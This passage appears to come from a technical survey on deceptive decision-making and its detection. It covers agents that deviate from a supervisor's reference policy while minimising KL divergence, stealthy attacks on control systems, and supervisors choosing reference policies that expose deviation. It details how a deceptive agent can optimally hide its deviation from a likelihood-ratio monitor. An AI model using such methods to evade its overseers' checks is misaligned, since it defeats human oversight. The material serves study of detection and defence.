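Z_t(s) = Σ R(a | s)·exp( −c_t(s, a)/λ )·Z_{t+1}( F_t(s, a) )

This is linear in Z. Substituting it into itself until the final time gives

Z_t(s) = E_R[ exp( −(cost from time t onward)/λ ) ]

The right side is an average over runs of the reference policy, so the agent can calculate it without knowing its own best policy.

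A vehicle with two steps to go shows how this works. At each step, the reference policy steers left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8. Steering left twice avoids the dangerous ground. Steering left and then right costs one unit, and steering right at the first step costs two, whatever follows. With λ = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Path | Reference probability | exp(−cost/λ) | Product | Agent's probability |
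|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.04 | 1 | 0.0400 | 0.524 |
| Left, right | 0.16 | 0.135 | 0.0217 | 0.284 |
| Right first | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.0147 | 0.192 |

The products add up to Z = 0.0763, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The agent steers left with probability 0.81 at the first step and, if it did so, with probability 0.65 at the second. It deviates more at the first step because a wrong turn there loses more reward.

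The same calculation fails when the environment is random. The exact recursion averages J over the next states and then takes the exponential, whereas the linear one averages the exponentials. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on the wind. The expected cost is 0.5, but with λ = 0.5 the linear recursion gives −0.5·log( (1 + e⁻²)/2 ), or about 0.28, as if the agent could make the favorable wind more likely. Like the drone operator at the headland, the agent can choose its route but not the wind.

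### Choosing actions by simulation

An average over runs of the reference policy is easy to estimate, because the agent knows that policy and can simulate it. At each time step, the agent of Patil and colleagues goes through four operations:

1. It simulates N runs from its current state under the reference policy.
2. It gives each run the weight exp(−cost/λ).
3. It picks one run at random, with probability proportional to the weights.
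4. It takes the first action of that run and discards the rest.

From the next state, the agent starts again with new simulations. In the two-step example, about 40 of 1,000 simulated runs would steer left twice, with a total weight of 40, and about 160 would steer left and then right, with a total weight of 21.7. The other 800 would have a total weight of 14.7. The agent would therefore pick a run that begins with a left turn about 81 percent of the time, as it should.

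By the law of large numbers, the average weight of the runs approaches Z_t(s) as N grows. The share of the total weight belonging to runs that begin with a particular action approaches that action's probability under the best policy. The agent thus samples from its best policy without computing it. The simulated runs are independent, so a graphics processor can generate them in parallel while the vehicle is moving.

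The method depends on finding good runs by chance. If the reference policy avoided the danger only once in ten million runs, 100,000 simulations would almost certainly contain no such run, and the agent would have nothing to imitate. The 2023 paper proves convergence but does not establish how many samples are enough. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, studies that question for linear systems with quadratic costs.

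Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, extend the approach to continuous time. They use simulation to compute the worst stealthy attack on a control system. They also let the controller adapt its policy to the attack, which makes the problem a zero-sum game.

### The vehicle experiment

In the 2023 paper's example, a supervisor wants a vehicle to drive from the origin to a disk centered 45 units away as fast as possible and to inspect the region on the way. Some of the ground in between is under fire, and the agent would rather avoid it.

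The vehicle's state consists of its position, speed and heading. At each of 50 time steps, the agent chooses an acceleration and a turning rate. The reference policy draws both from normal distributions with variance 0.5, whose means are set to steer the vehicle toward the disk at the speed needed to arrive on time. This randomness makes the agent's deviations harder to detect.

The agent's cost is the number of time steps it spends under fire. It simulates 100,000 runs before each action. Under the reference policy, only 4 percent of paths avoid the dangerous ground. Patil and colleagues report the share of safe paths for three values of λ. The other columns are calculated from these shares:

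| λ | Safe paths | Log-likelihood ratio of a safe path | D(Q‖R) lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 2.48 | 0.87 and 2.31 |
| 2 | 62% | 2.74 | 1.35 and 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 3.16 | 2.80 and 3.04 |

The calculation uses the fact that, in a deterministic environment, the agent reweights whole paths. For a path ξ with cost C(ξ),

log( Q(ξ)/R(ξ) ) = log(1/Z) − C(ξ)/λ

where Z is the value at the starting state. A safe path has zero cost, so the agent makes every safe path 1/Z times as likely as the supervisor expects. For λ = 3, this factor is 0.48/0.04 = 12, and its logarithm is 2.48. No path can have a higher ratio, since costs are never negative.

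The divergence is the average of this ratio under the agent's policy. It is at least the coin-flip bound, d(0.48‖0.04) = 0.87, and at most 2.48 − 0.52/3 = 2.31, because the 52 percent of paths that are not safe each spend at least one time step under fire. If λ approached zero, the agent would follow only safe paths, in their original proportions, and the divergence would approach log(1/0.04), about 3.22.

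A supervisor who knows where the dangerous ground is can run the likelihood-ratio test by counting the time steps a vehicle spends there, since the ratio depends on nothing else. If the supervisor flags every vehicle that avoids the danger entirely, it wrongly flags 4 percent of honest vehicles. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with that false-alarm rate catches the deceptive vehicle more often. The detection rates are 48, 62 and 94 percent, the same as the shares of safe paths, because this test catches the deceptive agent every time it achieves its goal of avoiding the danger.

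### A missing logarithm

Patil and colleagues also plot the expected log-likelihood ratio over time for the three values of λ, on a vertical axis that runs from 0 to 80. The ratios calculated here are far smaller. Rounding or sampling error can't explain the difference, because even if only 1 percent of reference paths were safe, the ratio for λ = 0.5 could not exceed log(94), or about 4.5.

The printed formula for the plotted quantity probably explains the discrepancy. At each step, the agent picks a simulated run with probability equal to the run's share of the total weight. Under the reference policy, each of the N runs would have probability 1/N. The step should therefore add

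log( (weight of the chosen run/total weight) / (1/N) )

In both available copies of the paper, the formula adds up the likelihood ratios without taking their logarithms. An honest agent would then get 1 per step and reach 50 after 50 steps, although its true log-likelihood ratio is zero. For a deceptive agent, the average ratio is above 1, so the sum would end above 50. The plot's axis goes up to 80, which fits this sum and suggests that the plot also omits the logarithm.

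They conclude from the plot that a lower λ leads to a larger deviation. This holds whatever the plot shows, since reducing the penalty on divergence never makes an agent choose less of it. But the plotted values are not divergences, so they are unsuitable for estimating how many runs would expose the vehicle. By the rule of thumb log(100)/D(Q‖R), the supervisor would need between two and six runs for λ = 3 and about two for λ = 0.5.

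### The reward–detectability frontier

The three values of λ correspond to three points on the reward–detectability frontier. This curve is the graph of f, where f(v) is the smallest divergence D(Q‖R) among all policies whose expected reward is at least v. If the agent has costs, its reward is the negative of the cost. Let v₀ be the expected reward of the reference policy. Then f(v) is zero for v up to v₀ and never decreases after that.

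The frontier is convex, by the coin-toss argument from the four-state example. An agent that chooses at random before each run between the best policies for rewards v₁ and v₂, with probabilities θ and 1 − θ, has an expected reward of at least θ·v₁ + (1 − θ)·v₂ and a divergence of at most θ·f(v₁) + (1 − θ)·f(v₂). Therefore

f( θ·v₁ + (1 − θ)·v₂ ) ≤ θ·f(v₁) + (1 − θ)·f(v₂)

Each further unit of reward therefore requires at least as much additional divergence as the one before. The argument holds whatever the supervisor observes, even if that is only states.

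An agent with weight λ minimizes λ·f(v) − v. At the minimum, the derivative is zero, which gives

f′(v) = 1/λ

The agent stops where one more unit of reward would add 1/λ units of divergence. An agent that must achieve a given reward v can find the slope of the frontier there and set λ to one over that slope. Because the curve is convex, the weighted problem has its minimum at v. The weighted problem therefore leads to the same policies as the constrained problem, which Karabag and colleagues solve as a convex program. An agent that has only the weighted method can try a value of λ, check the resulting reward, and lower λ if the reward is too small.

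In the four-state MDP, the reward is the probability ν of reaching s₃. The best policy attains the coin-flip bound, so the frontier is d(ν‖0.1), with slope log( 9ν/(1 − ν) ). The first-order number of runs is again calculated for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Success probability ν | Smallest divergence | Matching λ | Runs to expose the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (reference) | 0 | infinite | never |
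| 0.2 | 0.044 | 1.23 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.74 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.303 | 0 | 2 |

Raising ν from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.044 to the divergence, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.545, about twelve times as much. The slope is infinite at ν = 1, so an agent that gives divergence any positive weight λ will sometimes fail, because a few failures make its record noticeably more plausible.

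### Small gains over many runs

Near the reference policy, the frontier is almost flat. For a small gain δ in success probability, the earlier approximation for small deviations becomes

d(p + δ‖p) ≈ δ² / ( 2p·(1 − p) )

Halving the gain divides the divergence by four, so an agent that deviates only slightly gets far more reward per unit of divergence than one that deviates a lot.

Now suppose the supervisor watches n runs and the agent wants to keep the total divergence below a budget B. By convexity, it should spread the budget evenly, using B/n in each run. Setting this equal to δ²/(2p(1 − p)) gives

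δ ≈ √( 2p·(1 − p)·B/n )

The gain per run falls as 1/√n, so the expected number of extra successes over all n runs grows only as √n.

With B = 0.5 in the four-state MDP, Pinsker's inequality implies that the supervisor's two error rates add up to at least 0.5, whatever test it uses. Since p is 0.1, the formula becomes δ ≈ 0.3/√n. The table compares this approximation with the exact solution of d(0.1 + δ‖0.1) = 0.5/n.

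| Runs n | Gain per run, formula | Gain per run, exact | Extra successes in total | Successes of an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.395 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.107 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0300 | 0.0313 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.00300 | 0.00301 | 30 | 1,000 |

The agent can multiply its chance of success by almost five over a single run, but it can increase its successes by only 3 percent over 10,000 runs. If it used the whole budget on one of 100 runs and followed the reference policy in the others, it would gain 0.4 successes instead of 3.1.

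The square root comes from chance variation in an honest agent's number of successes, which has a standard deviation of √(n·p·(1 − p)), or 3 for 100 runs and 30 for 10,000. With a budget of 0.5, a deceptive agent can hide about one standard deviation of extra successes however many runs the supervisor watches, but it must know that number in advance. An agent that plans for 100 runs and keeps the same policy for 10,000 uses a hundred times its budget.

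When the agent controls only some of the randomness, divergence still grows roughly with the square of a small gain, but the same gain requires more divergence. The drone operator who wants pictures of the harbor has to pass the headland two percentage points more often for each extra percentage point of success. For a small gain δ in his probability of success, the divergence is about δ²/0.08, compared with δ²/0.18 under full control, so he can gain only two-thirds as much for the same divergence.

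The law does not apply if the agent can gain something at zero divergence. This can happen when the supervisor cannot tell some states apart, as in the earlier example where the agent reached s₃ in a fifth of its runs while the supervisor saw exactly what it expected. The agent can then keep the same gain in every run, however many runs there are.

### Misleading an observer about the reward

All of this assumes the supervisor has a reference policy to compare the agent against. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, study an adversary who has no such policy. The adversary watches a system and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the system's reward. The system is designed to lead the adversary to a wrong conclusion.

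Inverse reinforcement learning relies on how often the system visits each state and takes each action. The researchers therefore change the occupation measures x(s, a), here with later visits discounted. They add a term with weight β to the system's expected reward, in one of three forms:

- In diversionary deception, the adversary should draw any false conclusion. The system receives a bonus of β·Σ( x(s, a) − x*(s, a) )², where x* belongs to the policy with the highest reward.
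- In targeted deception, the adversary should draw a particular false conclusion. The system pays a penalty of β times the squared distance from occupation measures that fit the false goal.
- In equivocal deception, a real and a false goal should look equally likely. The penalty is β times the squared difference between the total visits to the two.

The targeted and equivocal versions are convex quadratic programs. The diversionary version is harder to solve because it maximizes a convex function, which may have many local maxima. For all three, Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the lost reward that grows in proportion to β.

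The network used to test the method has five agents, of which one or two do the real work and the rest are decoys. Each agent can wait, defend itself or reset while attackers try to compromise it. The adversary watches 500 runs of 500 steps and attacks the agent that seems most important. Without deception, it almost always picks an agent that isn't a decoy.

| Type of deception | β | Share of the best possible reward kept, two scenarios |
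|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 98.04% and 99.07% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 99.95% and 99.90% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 99.99% and 99.98% |

With targeted deception at this β, an adversary that estimates the reward with a neural network chose one of the intended decoys in all 100 trials. A larger weight on deception does not always deceive the adversary better. With diversionary deception, it never chose a real agent at β = 0.4, but at β = 0.9, in the scenario with one real agent, it chose that agent in 42 of 100 trials.

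The small losses are probably due partly to the setup. Each decoy carries only 1 percent of a real agent's reward, so the system can change the decoys' behavior while losing almost no reward. The proven limits are much looser than the simulated results. In the scenario with two real agents, they guarantee 80 percent of the reward for diversionary deception only up to β of about 0.24, yet the simulated system kept 99 percent at 0.4.

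Like the L2 distance in the street example, the squared differences treat a change to a rare action the same as an equal change to a common one, so they do not measure how much evidence the behavior provides. That matters less here because the adversary does not test for deviations. If the adversary knew the policy with the highest reward and tested for deviations from it, diversionary deception would be a poor strategy, since it rewards the system for moving away from that policy.

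## Linear control systems watched over a long time

A power plant or an autopilot may run indefinitely, so the supervisor has one growing record instead of many separate runs. As on the drone's endless route, any constant deviation makes the total divergence infinite, but the divergence per time step is still a useful measure.

### The divergence rate

Let Qₖ and Rₖ be the distributions of the first k observations, with and without the deviation. The divergence rate is

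lim (1/k)·D(Qₖ‖Rₖ), as k grows

For stationary policies in an MDP, the chain rule turns this limit into a weighted average of the one-step divergences. Each state's weight is the long-run share of time the agent spends there under its own policy.

Suppose the drone operator flies fast with probability 0.6 after a late leg and with the prescribed probability of 0.9 after a punctual one, and the supervisor sees the flight mode. A leg then ends late with probability 0.32 after a late leg and 0.23 after a punctual one, so in the long run about 25 percent of legs end late. The operator's divergence is 0.311 on each leg that follows a late one and zero on the others, so it averages about 0.079 per leg.

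### The system, the estimator and the adversary

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, use the divergence rate to limit the damage that a hidden adversary can do to a control system. The system is linear and has Gaussian noise:

sₖ₊₁ = A·sₖ + B·uₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C·sₖ + vₖ

Here sₖ is the state at time k, uₖ is the command, yₖ is the sensor reading, and wₖ and vₖ are independent noise. A, B and C are fixed matrices, or numbers if the system has one state variable, one input and one sensor.

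The controller can't measure the state directly, so it uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state. At each step, the filter predicts the next reading from past readings and commands, then uses the prediction error to correct its estimate. In normal operation, the prediction errors are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and a constant variance σ². The supervisor can compute the errors from the readings and the readings from the errors, so the divergence is the same for both.

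The adversary intercepts the commands on their way to the system and replaces them. The filter still uses the original commands to compute its estimate, so the estimate gets worse. The adversary knows the system's parameters and the original commands, but not the noise in advance.

This adversary aims only to make the supervisor's estimate as poor as possible, while the agent in the reference-policy problem has a task of its own, such as bringing the system to a particular state. Bai and colleagues therefore maximize the estimation error at a fixed level of detectability, whereas Karabag and colleagues fix the task and look for the least detectable way to achieve it.

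### ε-stealthiness

Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no test the supervisor could run flags it more often than it flags normal operation. This holds only if the divergence is zero at all times.

The weaker condition, ε-stealthiness, concerns tests the supervisor could use that miss the attack with probability at most δ at every time k, for some fixed δ between 0 and 1. The attack is ε-stealthy if the false-alarm rate of every such test shrinks no faster than roughly exp(−ε·k). *Security in Stochastic Control Systems* introduced this condition for systems with one input and one output.

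The definition limits only one of the two error exponents. *Stealthy actuator signal attacks in stochastic control systems* uses a variant that limits the exponents of both the false-alarm probability and the detection probability.

### The Chernoff–Stein argument for dependent observations

The proof of the Chernoff–Stein lemma uses the independence of runs only to apply the law of large numbers, which makes the log-likelihood ratio per run converge to its expected value. Readings from one continuing process depend on each other, but the ratio per reading still converges if the process is ergodic, meaning that averages over one long record approach the expected values.

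Let Λₖ be the log-likelihood ratio of the first k readings. If Λₖ/k converges to the divergence rate under attack, the earlier proof still applies, and the best false-alarm exponent achievable with a capped miss probability equals the divergence rate. An ergodic attack is therefore ε-stealthy exactly when its divergence rate is at most ε.

Bai and colleagues also claim that every ε-stealthy attack, ergodic or not, has a divergence rate of at most ε. Their proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, and the claim is false. Suppose the adversary tosses a coin once, at the start. On heads it never interferes, and on tails it interferes heavily, at a divergence rate r. A supervisor that may miss at most 40 percent of attacks must flag at least a fifth of the heads cases, even if it flags every tails case. The heads cases look exactly like normal operation, so the supervisor's false-alarm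 rate never falls below 20 percent. The attack is therefore ε-stealthy for every ε, although its divergence rate is r/2 and r can be arbitrarily large.

The example depends on the cap on missed attacks. A supervisor that may miss 60 percent of attacks can ignore the heads cases and catch nearly all the others, while its false-alarm probability shrinks at the rate r. The limit derived next holds for adversaries whose divergence rate is at most ε.

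### The limit with one sensor

Let x be the long-run average of the squared prediction error under attack, divided by its normal value σ². If the attacked errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the divergence per step between variances xσ² and σ² is

½·(x − 1 − log x)

No other attack with the same x has a lower divergence rate. To see why, write the divergence per step as

−(entropy per step under attack) + ½·log(2πσ²) + x/2

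where the entropy of a continuous variable with density f is −∫ f·log f. The last two terms come from the normal distribution of the errors and depend on the attack only through x. For a given x, the adversary therefore wants the entropy to be as large as possible. Dependence between the errors lowers it. Among variables with the same mean square, the Gaussian with mean zero has the greatest entropy. Because the logarithm is concave, a variance that changes over time also lowers the total compared with a constant one. The entropy per step is therefore at most ½·log(2πe·xσ²), and substituting this gives the formula above.

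A divergence rate of at most ε thus implies x − 1 − log x ≤ 2ε. The largest x that satisfies this is the solution above 1 of

x = 2ε + 1 + log x

This agrees with the paper's bound for a single sensor. For ε = 0.1, x is about 1.77, so the adversary can raise the variance of the prediction error by at most about 77 percent.

The factor applies to the error in predicting the reading, which includes sensor noise. The error in the state estimate can grow by a larger factor, because the adversary does not have to increase the sensor noise. As an invented example, suppose a drone's altitude changes each second by the commanded amount plus a gust with variance 0.5 square meters, and its altimeter has noise with variance 1. The filter's equations give a variance of 1 for the error in the predicted altitude and 2 for the error in the predicted reading. If the adversary raises the variance of the reading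 error from 2 to 3.54, sensor noise still accounts for 1, so the variance of the altitude error rises from 1 to 2.54.

| Divergence rate ε | Limit on x | Altitude error variance (normally 1) | First-order steps to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 4,605 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.43 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 2.54 | 46 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 8.01 | 5 |

Bai and colleagues note that the limit grows linearly for large ε, with a slope that approaches 2. For small ε, expanding the logarithm gives x ≈ 1 + 2√ε, the square-root law again. Suppose the adversary has a total divergence budget of 0.5 over 1,000 steps, the same budget as the agent in the four-state MDP. Then ε is 0.0005, so the adversary can raise the variance of the prediction error by only about 4.5 percent. With the same budget over 4,000 steps, it can raise the variance by about half as much.

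### How the supervisor detects the attack

At the limit, the attacked prediction errors are still independent and Gaussian, but their variance is larger. The likelihood-ratio test then reduces to summing the squared prediction errors and flagging a total above a threshold. The supervisor can set this threshold from normal operation alone, as it can when counting successes in the four-state example.

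For ε = 0.1 and 46 steps, a supervisor that allows 1 percent false alarms misses the attack about 29 percent of the time. It needs about 134 steps to reduce both error rates to 1 percent, nearly three times the first-order estimate. If it caps false alarms instead of misses, the relevant exponent is the divergence with its arguments reversed, only about 0.068 per step.

Patil and colleagues also discuss this gap between the exponent and the actual errors in their 2025 paper on stealthy attacks. They warn that KL divergence may be an unsuitable measure of stealth when the supervisor watches for a limited time. They leave finding a better measure to future work, but consider it especially important where the supervisor must detect an attack as fast as possible.

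A supervisor should not rely on the sum of squares alone, because an attack need not be the optimal one. Bai and colleagues split the divergence rate into two parts, averaged over time:

(information that past errors give about the next one) + (divergence of a single error from its normal distribution)

The first part is the mutual information, which is zero when the errors are independent. Suppose an attack leaves the variance of the errors unchanged but makes each error depend on the past only through a correlation of 0.3 with the previous error. The sum of squares has the same average as in normal operation, but the mutual information is −½·log(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.047 per step. By the rule of thumb, a test that also uses correlations needs about 98 steps.

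### Several sensors

With N sensors, Bai and colleagues weight the errors in the predicted readings according to how accurate each prediction normally is. Let x(ε) be the limit for one sensor at rate ε. The adversary can increase the weighted total by at most

N·( x(ε/N) − 1 )

For ε = 0.1 and four sensors, x(0.025) is about 1.35, so the adversary can raise the variance of each prediction error by 35 percent, compared with 77 percent for one sensor. However, the weighted total rises by 1.40 instead of 0.77. For small ε, this increase grows with the square root of the number of sensors.

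The adversary can attain this limit if the system is right-invertible, which means that suitable commands can produce any desired sequence of changes in the readings. This requires at least as many inputs as sensors. In such systems, the adversary needs no information about the running system except the original command, and knowing the state or seeing the readings would not help it do more damage. Hiding the sensor data while leaving the commands readable therefore doesn't lower the limit.

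If the system is not right-invertible, the adversary may be unable to shape the prediction errors as needed to reach the limit. In a numerical example with two inputs and three sensors, Bai and colleagues compared the limit with the damage from an attack they did not claim was optimal. The damage was fairly close to the limit but below it, so the maximum possible damage lies somewhere between the two.

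### Errors that the sensors do not show

Kung, Dey and Shi (2017) prove in *The Performance and Limitations of ϵ-Stealthy Attacks on Higher Order Systems* that when the state has several components, an ε-stealthy attack can in some cases cause damage of any size.

The two results can both be true because they may concern different kinds of damage. Bai and colleagues' result limits only the errors in the predicted readings. Suppose a building has two rooms that lose heat at different speeds, each with its own heating and cooling unit, and a single sensor measures their average temperature. An adversary that controls both units can make one room hotter and the other colder by the same amount. This leaves the average unchanged, so the divergence is zero, but the filter's estimates for the two rooms can be wrong by any number of degrees.

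This invented building meets all the assumptions that Bai and colleagues make, including right-invertibility. Their corollary that a strictly stealthy attack cannot degrade performance at all is correct for their weighted error, since the filter still predicts the average temperature as well as before. But it doesn't protect the people in the rooms. The example also suggests adding a second thermometer, which no test on the existing readings can replace.

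The result changes when the adversary falsifies the readings but leaves the system alone. *Optimal Stealthy Attack under KL Divergence and Countermeasure with Randomized Threshold* (2017), by the same three researchers, studies this case. The divergence of each falsified reading from the predicted distribution of a genuine one must stay below a threshold at every step, not just on average. Under this condition, the estimation error is bounded even when the state has several components, and a Gaussian attack attains the bound.

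Their countermeasure relies on such an adversary adjusting its attack to a known threshold. If the estimator chooses the threshold at random, every attack has some probability of exceeding it. A cautious adversary can lower this probability by doing less damage, but cannot eliminate it.

### Disturbances at different frequencies

The calculation with one variance treats all prediction errors alike. But many systems fluctuate strongly at some frequencies and hardly at all at others, and an added disturbance is harder to notice where the normal fluctuations are large. Fang and Zhu formalize this for linear systems with Gaussian noise in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020).

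The power spectrum S(ω) of a signal describes how its variance is distributed over the frequencies ω. Let x(ω) be the spectrum of the sensor signal under attack, divided by its normal spectrum. For stationary Gaussian signals with mean zero, the divergence rate is the average over all frequencies of

½·( x(ω) − 1 − log x(ω) )

This is the one-sensor formula, applied to each frequency separately.

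Fang and Zhu measure damage by how far the attack moves the state from where it would otherwise have been, and ask for the lowest divergence rate at a given mean squared distance. For a stable system with one state and one sensor, where the added disturbance is independent of the commands and the noise, the minimum occurs when

x(ω) = 1/( 1 − ζ·S(ω) )

with S(ω) the normal spectrum and ζ a positive constant that depends on the required damage. The relative increase is greatest at the frequencies where the signal already fluctuates most.

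For example, suppose the normal spectrum is 3 on half of the frequencies and 1 on the other half, and the disturbance adds 1 to the sensor signal's variance. If the disturbance is equally strong at all frequencies, the divergence rate is about 0.088. If it is instead distributed to minimize the divergence rate, about 93 percent of its variance falls on the noisier half, and the rate drops to about 0.037. By the first-order estimate, the supervisor then needs about 2.4 times as many observations as in the equal-strength case. A disturbance of a given size is easiest to see at frequencies where the signal is normally quiet, but the minimizing disturbance puts little of its variance there, so the supervisor should not expect the clearest evidence at those frequencies.

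### A limit on the total instead of the rate

The total divergence can grow without limit at any positive rate, so the supervisor in the drone example will eventually detect the attack even at ε = 0.001. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) objects to ε-stealthiness for this reason and proposes a stricter condition that does not weaken with time. Under this condition, the error rates of any test must always add up to at least 1 − η, where η is a small fixed number.

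The adversary meets this condition if its total divergence never exceeds log(1/(1 − η²)), by the stronger form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. For η = 0.1, this limit is about 0.01 over the whole life of the system. An attack with a divergence rate of 0.1 accumulates about ten times that amount in a single step.

If the total divergence stays bounded, the divergence rate is zero, and by the limit of Bai and colleagues, the adversary cannot raise the long-run average of the weighted prediction error. It can cause only temporary or fading errors in what the sensors measure. Large lasting errors remain possible in parts of the state that the sensors do not show, as in the two-room building. The limit also does not cover nonlinear systems, and the 2022 paper states that attacks can satisfy its stricter condition in a large class of them.

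## Choosing a reference policy that exposes deviation

A supervisor that knows what the agent wants can choose a reference policy that leaves it little room to hide. Karabag and colleagues state this as a second optimization problem, in which the supervisor moves first and the agent responds with its best deceptive policy:

maximize over R the smallest D(Q‖R) that the agent can achieve with Q(the path enters G) ≥ ν, subject to R(the path completes task i) ≥ νᵢ for each of the supervisor's own tasks

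They know of no earlier work on designing reference policies in this way. A larger divergence generally lets the supervisor expose the agent in fewer runs.

In the four-state MDP, suppose the supervisor wants the agent to reach s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.9, while the agent wants to reach s₃ with probability 0.1. If the supervisor prescribes β, the agent can achieve both goals by obeying, because β leads to s₃ often enough. If the supervisor prescribes α instead, obeying completes the task with certainty and never leads to s₃, so any policy that can reach s₃ has infinite divergence from the reference policy.

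The supervisor's other tasks may rule out such a policy. Suppose α leads to the likelier of s₁ and s₂, and the supervisor also needs the less likely one in at least 5 percent of runs. Only β leads there, with probability 0.1, so the supervisor has to prescribe β at least half the time. The reference policy then reaches s₃ in at least 5 percent of runs. The agent can raise this to the 10 percent it needs by occasionally taking γ, at a divergence of only about 0.021. The supervisor now needs about 223 runs to expose the agent, by the first-order estimate for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, whereas a single visit to s₃ would otherwise have been enough.

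### Two local optima

The supervisor's problem is harder than the agent's, as the earlier MDP with target states q₁ and q₂ illustrates. There the agent must reach q₁ or q₂ with certainty, so it takes γ every time, whatever the reference policy. Let the supervisor have no task of its own. If the reference policy leads to q₁ with probability r₁ and to q₂ with probability r₂, the agent's divergence is

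0.4·log(0.4/r₁) + 0.6·log(0.6/r₂)

The divergence is 1.30 if the supervisor always prescribes α and 1.22 if it always prescribes β. Between the two, it dips to about 1.197, at a mix with 33 percent α. Adding some γ to any mix of α and β lowers the divergence, because it makes both q₁ and q₂ more likely. Both α and β are therefore local maxima. A supervisor that starts from a mix with 20 percent α and makes small improvements will end at β instead of the better policy, α.

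The cause is the convexity that made the agent's problem easy. The divergence is convex in R as well as in Q. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, but the function can have a separate local maximum at each corner of the region.

Karabag and colleagues conclude that no change of variables can make the problem convex. Suppose the supervisor described its stationary policies with different variables, related to the old ones by a continuous one-to-one correspondence. Policies close to β would still be close to it, so β would still be better than all nearby policies but worse than α. In a convex problem, every local optimum is global, so the new problem could not be convex either.

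Convexity also implies that a supervisor without tasks gains nothing from a random reference policy. Following such a policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy, possibly history-dependent, before each run. The agent can mix its best responses to these deterministic policies with the same probabilities. By convexity, its divergence is then at most the average of its divergences against each of them, so at least one deterministic policy works at least as well for the supervisor as the mixture. With a single decision and no tasks, the supervisor can therefore just try every action.

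### Why the problem is NP-hard

The argument above covers only changes of variables, but the NP-hardness proof shows that no method can find the best reference policy efficiently unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution. The proof links three problems.

The starting point is set partition, an NP-hard problem. Given a table of zeros and ones with n columns, the problem is to decide whether some set of columns has exactly one 1 in every row. For example, if the rows are harbors and the columns are possible flights, the question is whether some set of flights visits every harbor exactly once.

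In 1996, Tomomi Matsui encoded this question in the problem of minimizing a product of two linear functions under linear constraints. Let cᵢ be 1 if column i is selected and 0 if not, and let cᵢⱼ be 1 if columns i and j are both selected. The constraints allow fractions, but they require that cᵢᵢ = cᵢ and that the selected columns add up to 1 in every row. Now define

A = Σ Kⁱ·cᵢ and B = ΣΣ Kⁱ⁺ʲ·cᵢⱼ

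where K is a huge number. The product to be minimized is

(E + B + 2K²ⁿ·A)·(E + B − 2K²ⁿ·A) = (E + B)² − 4K⁴ⁿ·A²

with E = 2K⁴ⁿ − K. It is small when A is large and B is small. If every cᵢ is 0 or 1, then B equals A². A fractional cᵢ is greater than its own square, so it makes B too large for the given A. Matsui proved that the minimum is at most 4K⁸ⁿ exactly when the set partition problem has a solution.

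Karabag and colleagues then build an MDP in which the supervisor has to minimize this product. It has a single decision, with n² + n + 2 actions. The agent must reach a state w₁ with probability 0.5, and only one action makes this possible. That action leads to w₁ and another state w₂ equally often, so if the reference policy reaches them with probabilities k₁ and k₂, the agent's divergence is

−½·log(4·k₁·k₂)

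The supervisor maximizes the divergence by minimizing k₁·k₂. Both factors are linear in the probabilities of the prescribed actions, and the transition probabilities make them proportional to Matsui's two functions.

The constraints come from the supervisor's tasks. A reachability task can only require that something happens often enough, so it has to limit the use of an action indirectly. For each cᵢ, the MDP contains a state that the corresponding action never reaches but the other permitted actions sometimes do. Requiring the supervisor to reach this state often enough limits how often it can prescribe that action.

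The supervisor's problem is NP-hard because an efficient method for solving it would also solve set partition. In the main text, Karabag and colleagues describe the reduction backwards, from the supervisor's problem to set partition, which would not show that the supervisor's problem is hard. The full proof in the supplement has the correct direction, though a misprinted sign makes k₁ and k₂ equal.

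The agent has only one possible policy in this construction, and nobody has to plan ahead. The problem is hard because it combines a convex objective with many tasks, which can give the region of permitted reference policies exponentially many corners. Finding some policy that completes the tasks is much easier. If a run ends as soon as it reaches a target, the supervisor can find one with a linear program in the occupation measures, in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and tasks.

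NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. The proof sets K to n raised to the power n⁴, which has 437 digits for n = 5, and the transition probabilities need thousands of digits. Numbers this long are allowed because the number of digits grows only polynomially with n, but the proof is weak evidence of how hard the problem is on an ordinary street map.

### Searching for a local optimum

Karabag and colleagues propose two methods for finding a locally optimal reference policy. Both assume that the sets of states that a path never leaves are the same for every reference policy under consideration. Without this assumption, the supervisor might have to solve a separate problem for each possible collection of these sets, and the number of collections can grow exponentially with the number of states.

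One method replaces the agent's minimization by its dual, a maximization with the same optimal value. In the four-state MDP, where the agent can reweight paths freely, the dual has a single variable μ:

smallest D(Q‖R) = max over μ ≥ 0 of [ μ·ν − log(1 − p + p·exp(μ)) ]

Each value of μ gives a lower bound on the agent's divergence. For example, with p = 0.1 and ν = 0.2, μ = 0.5 gives 0.037, and the best choice, μ = 0.811, gives the true minimum of 0.0444. This best μ is also the slope of the reward–detectability frontier at ν, so it is the rate at which the minimum divergence rises with the required level of success. In a larger MDP, each constraint of the agent's convex program has its own dual variable.

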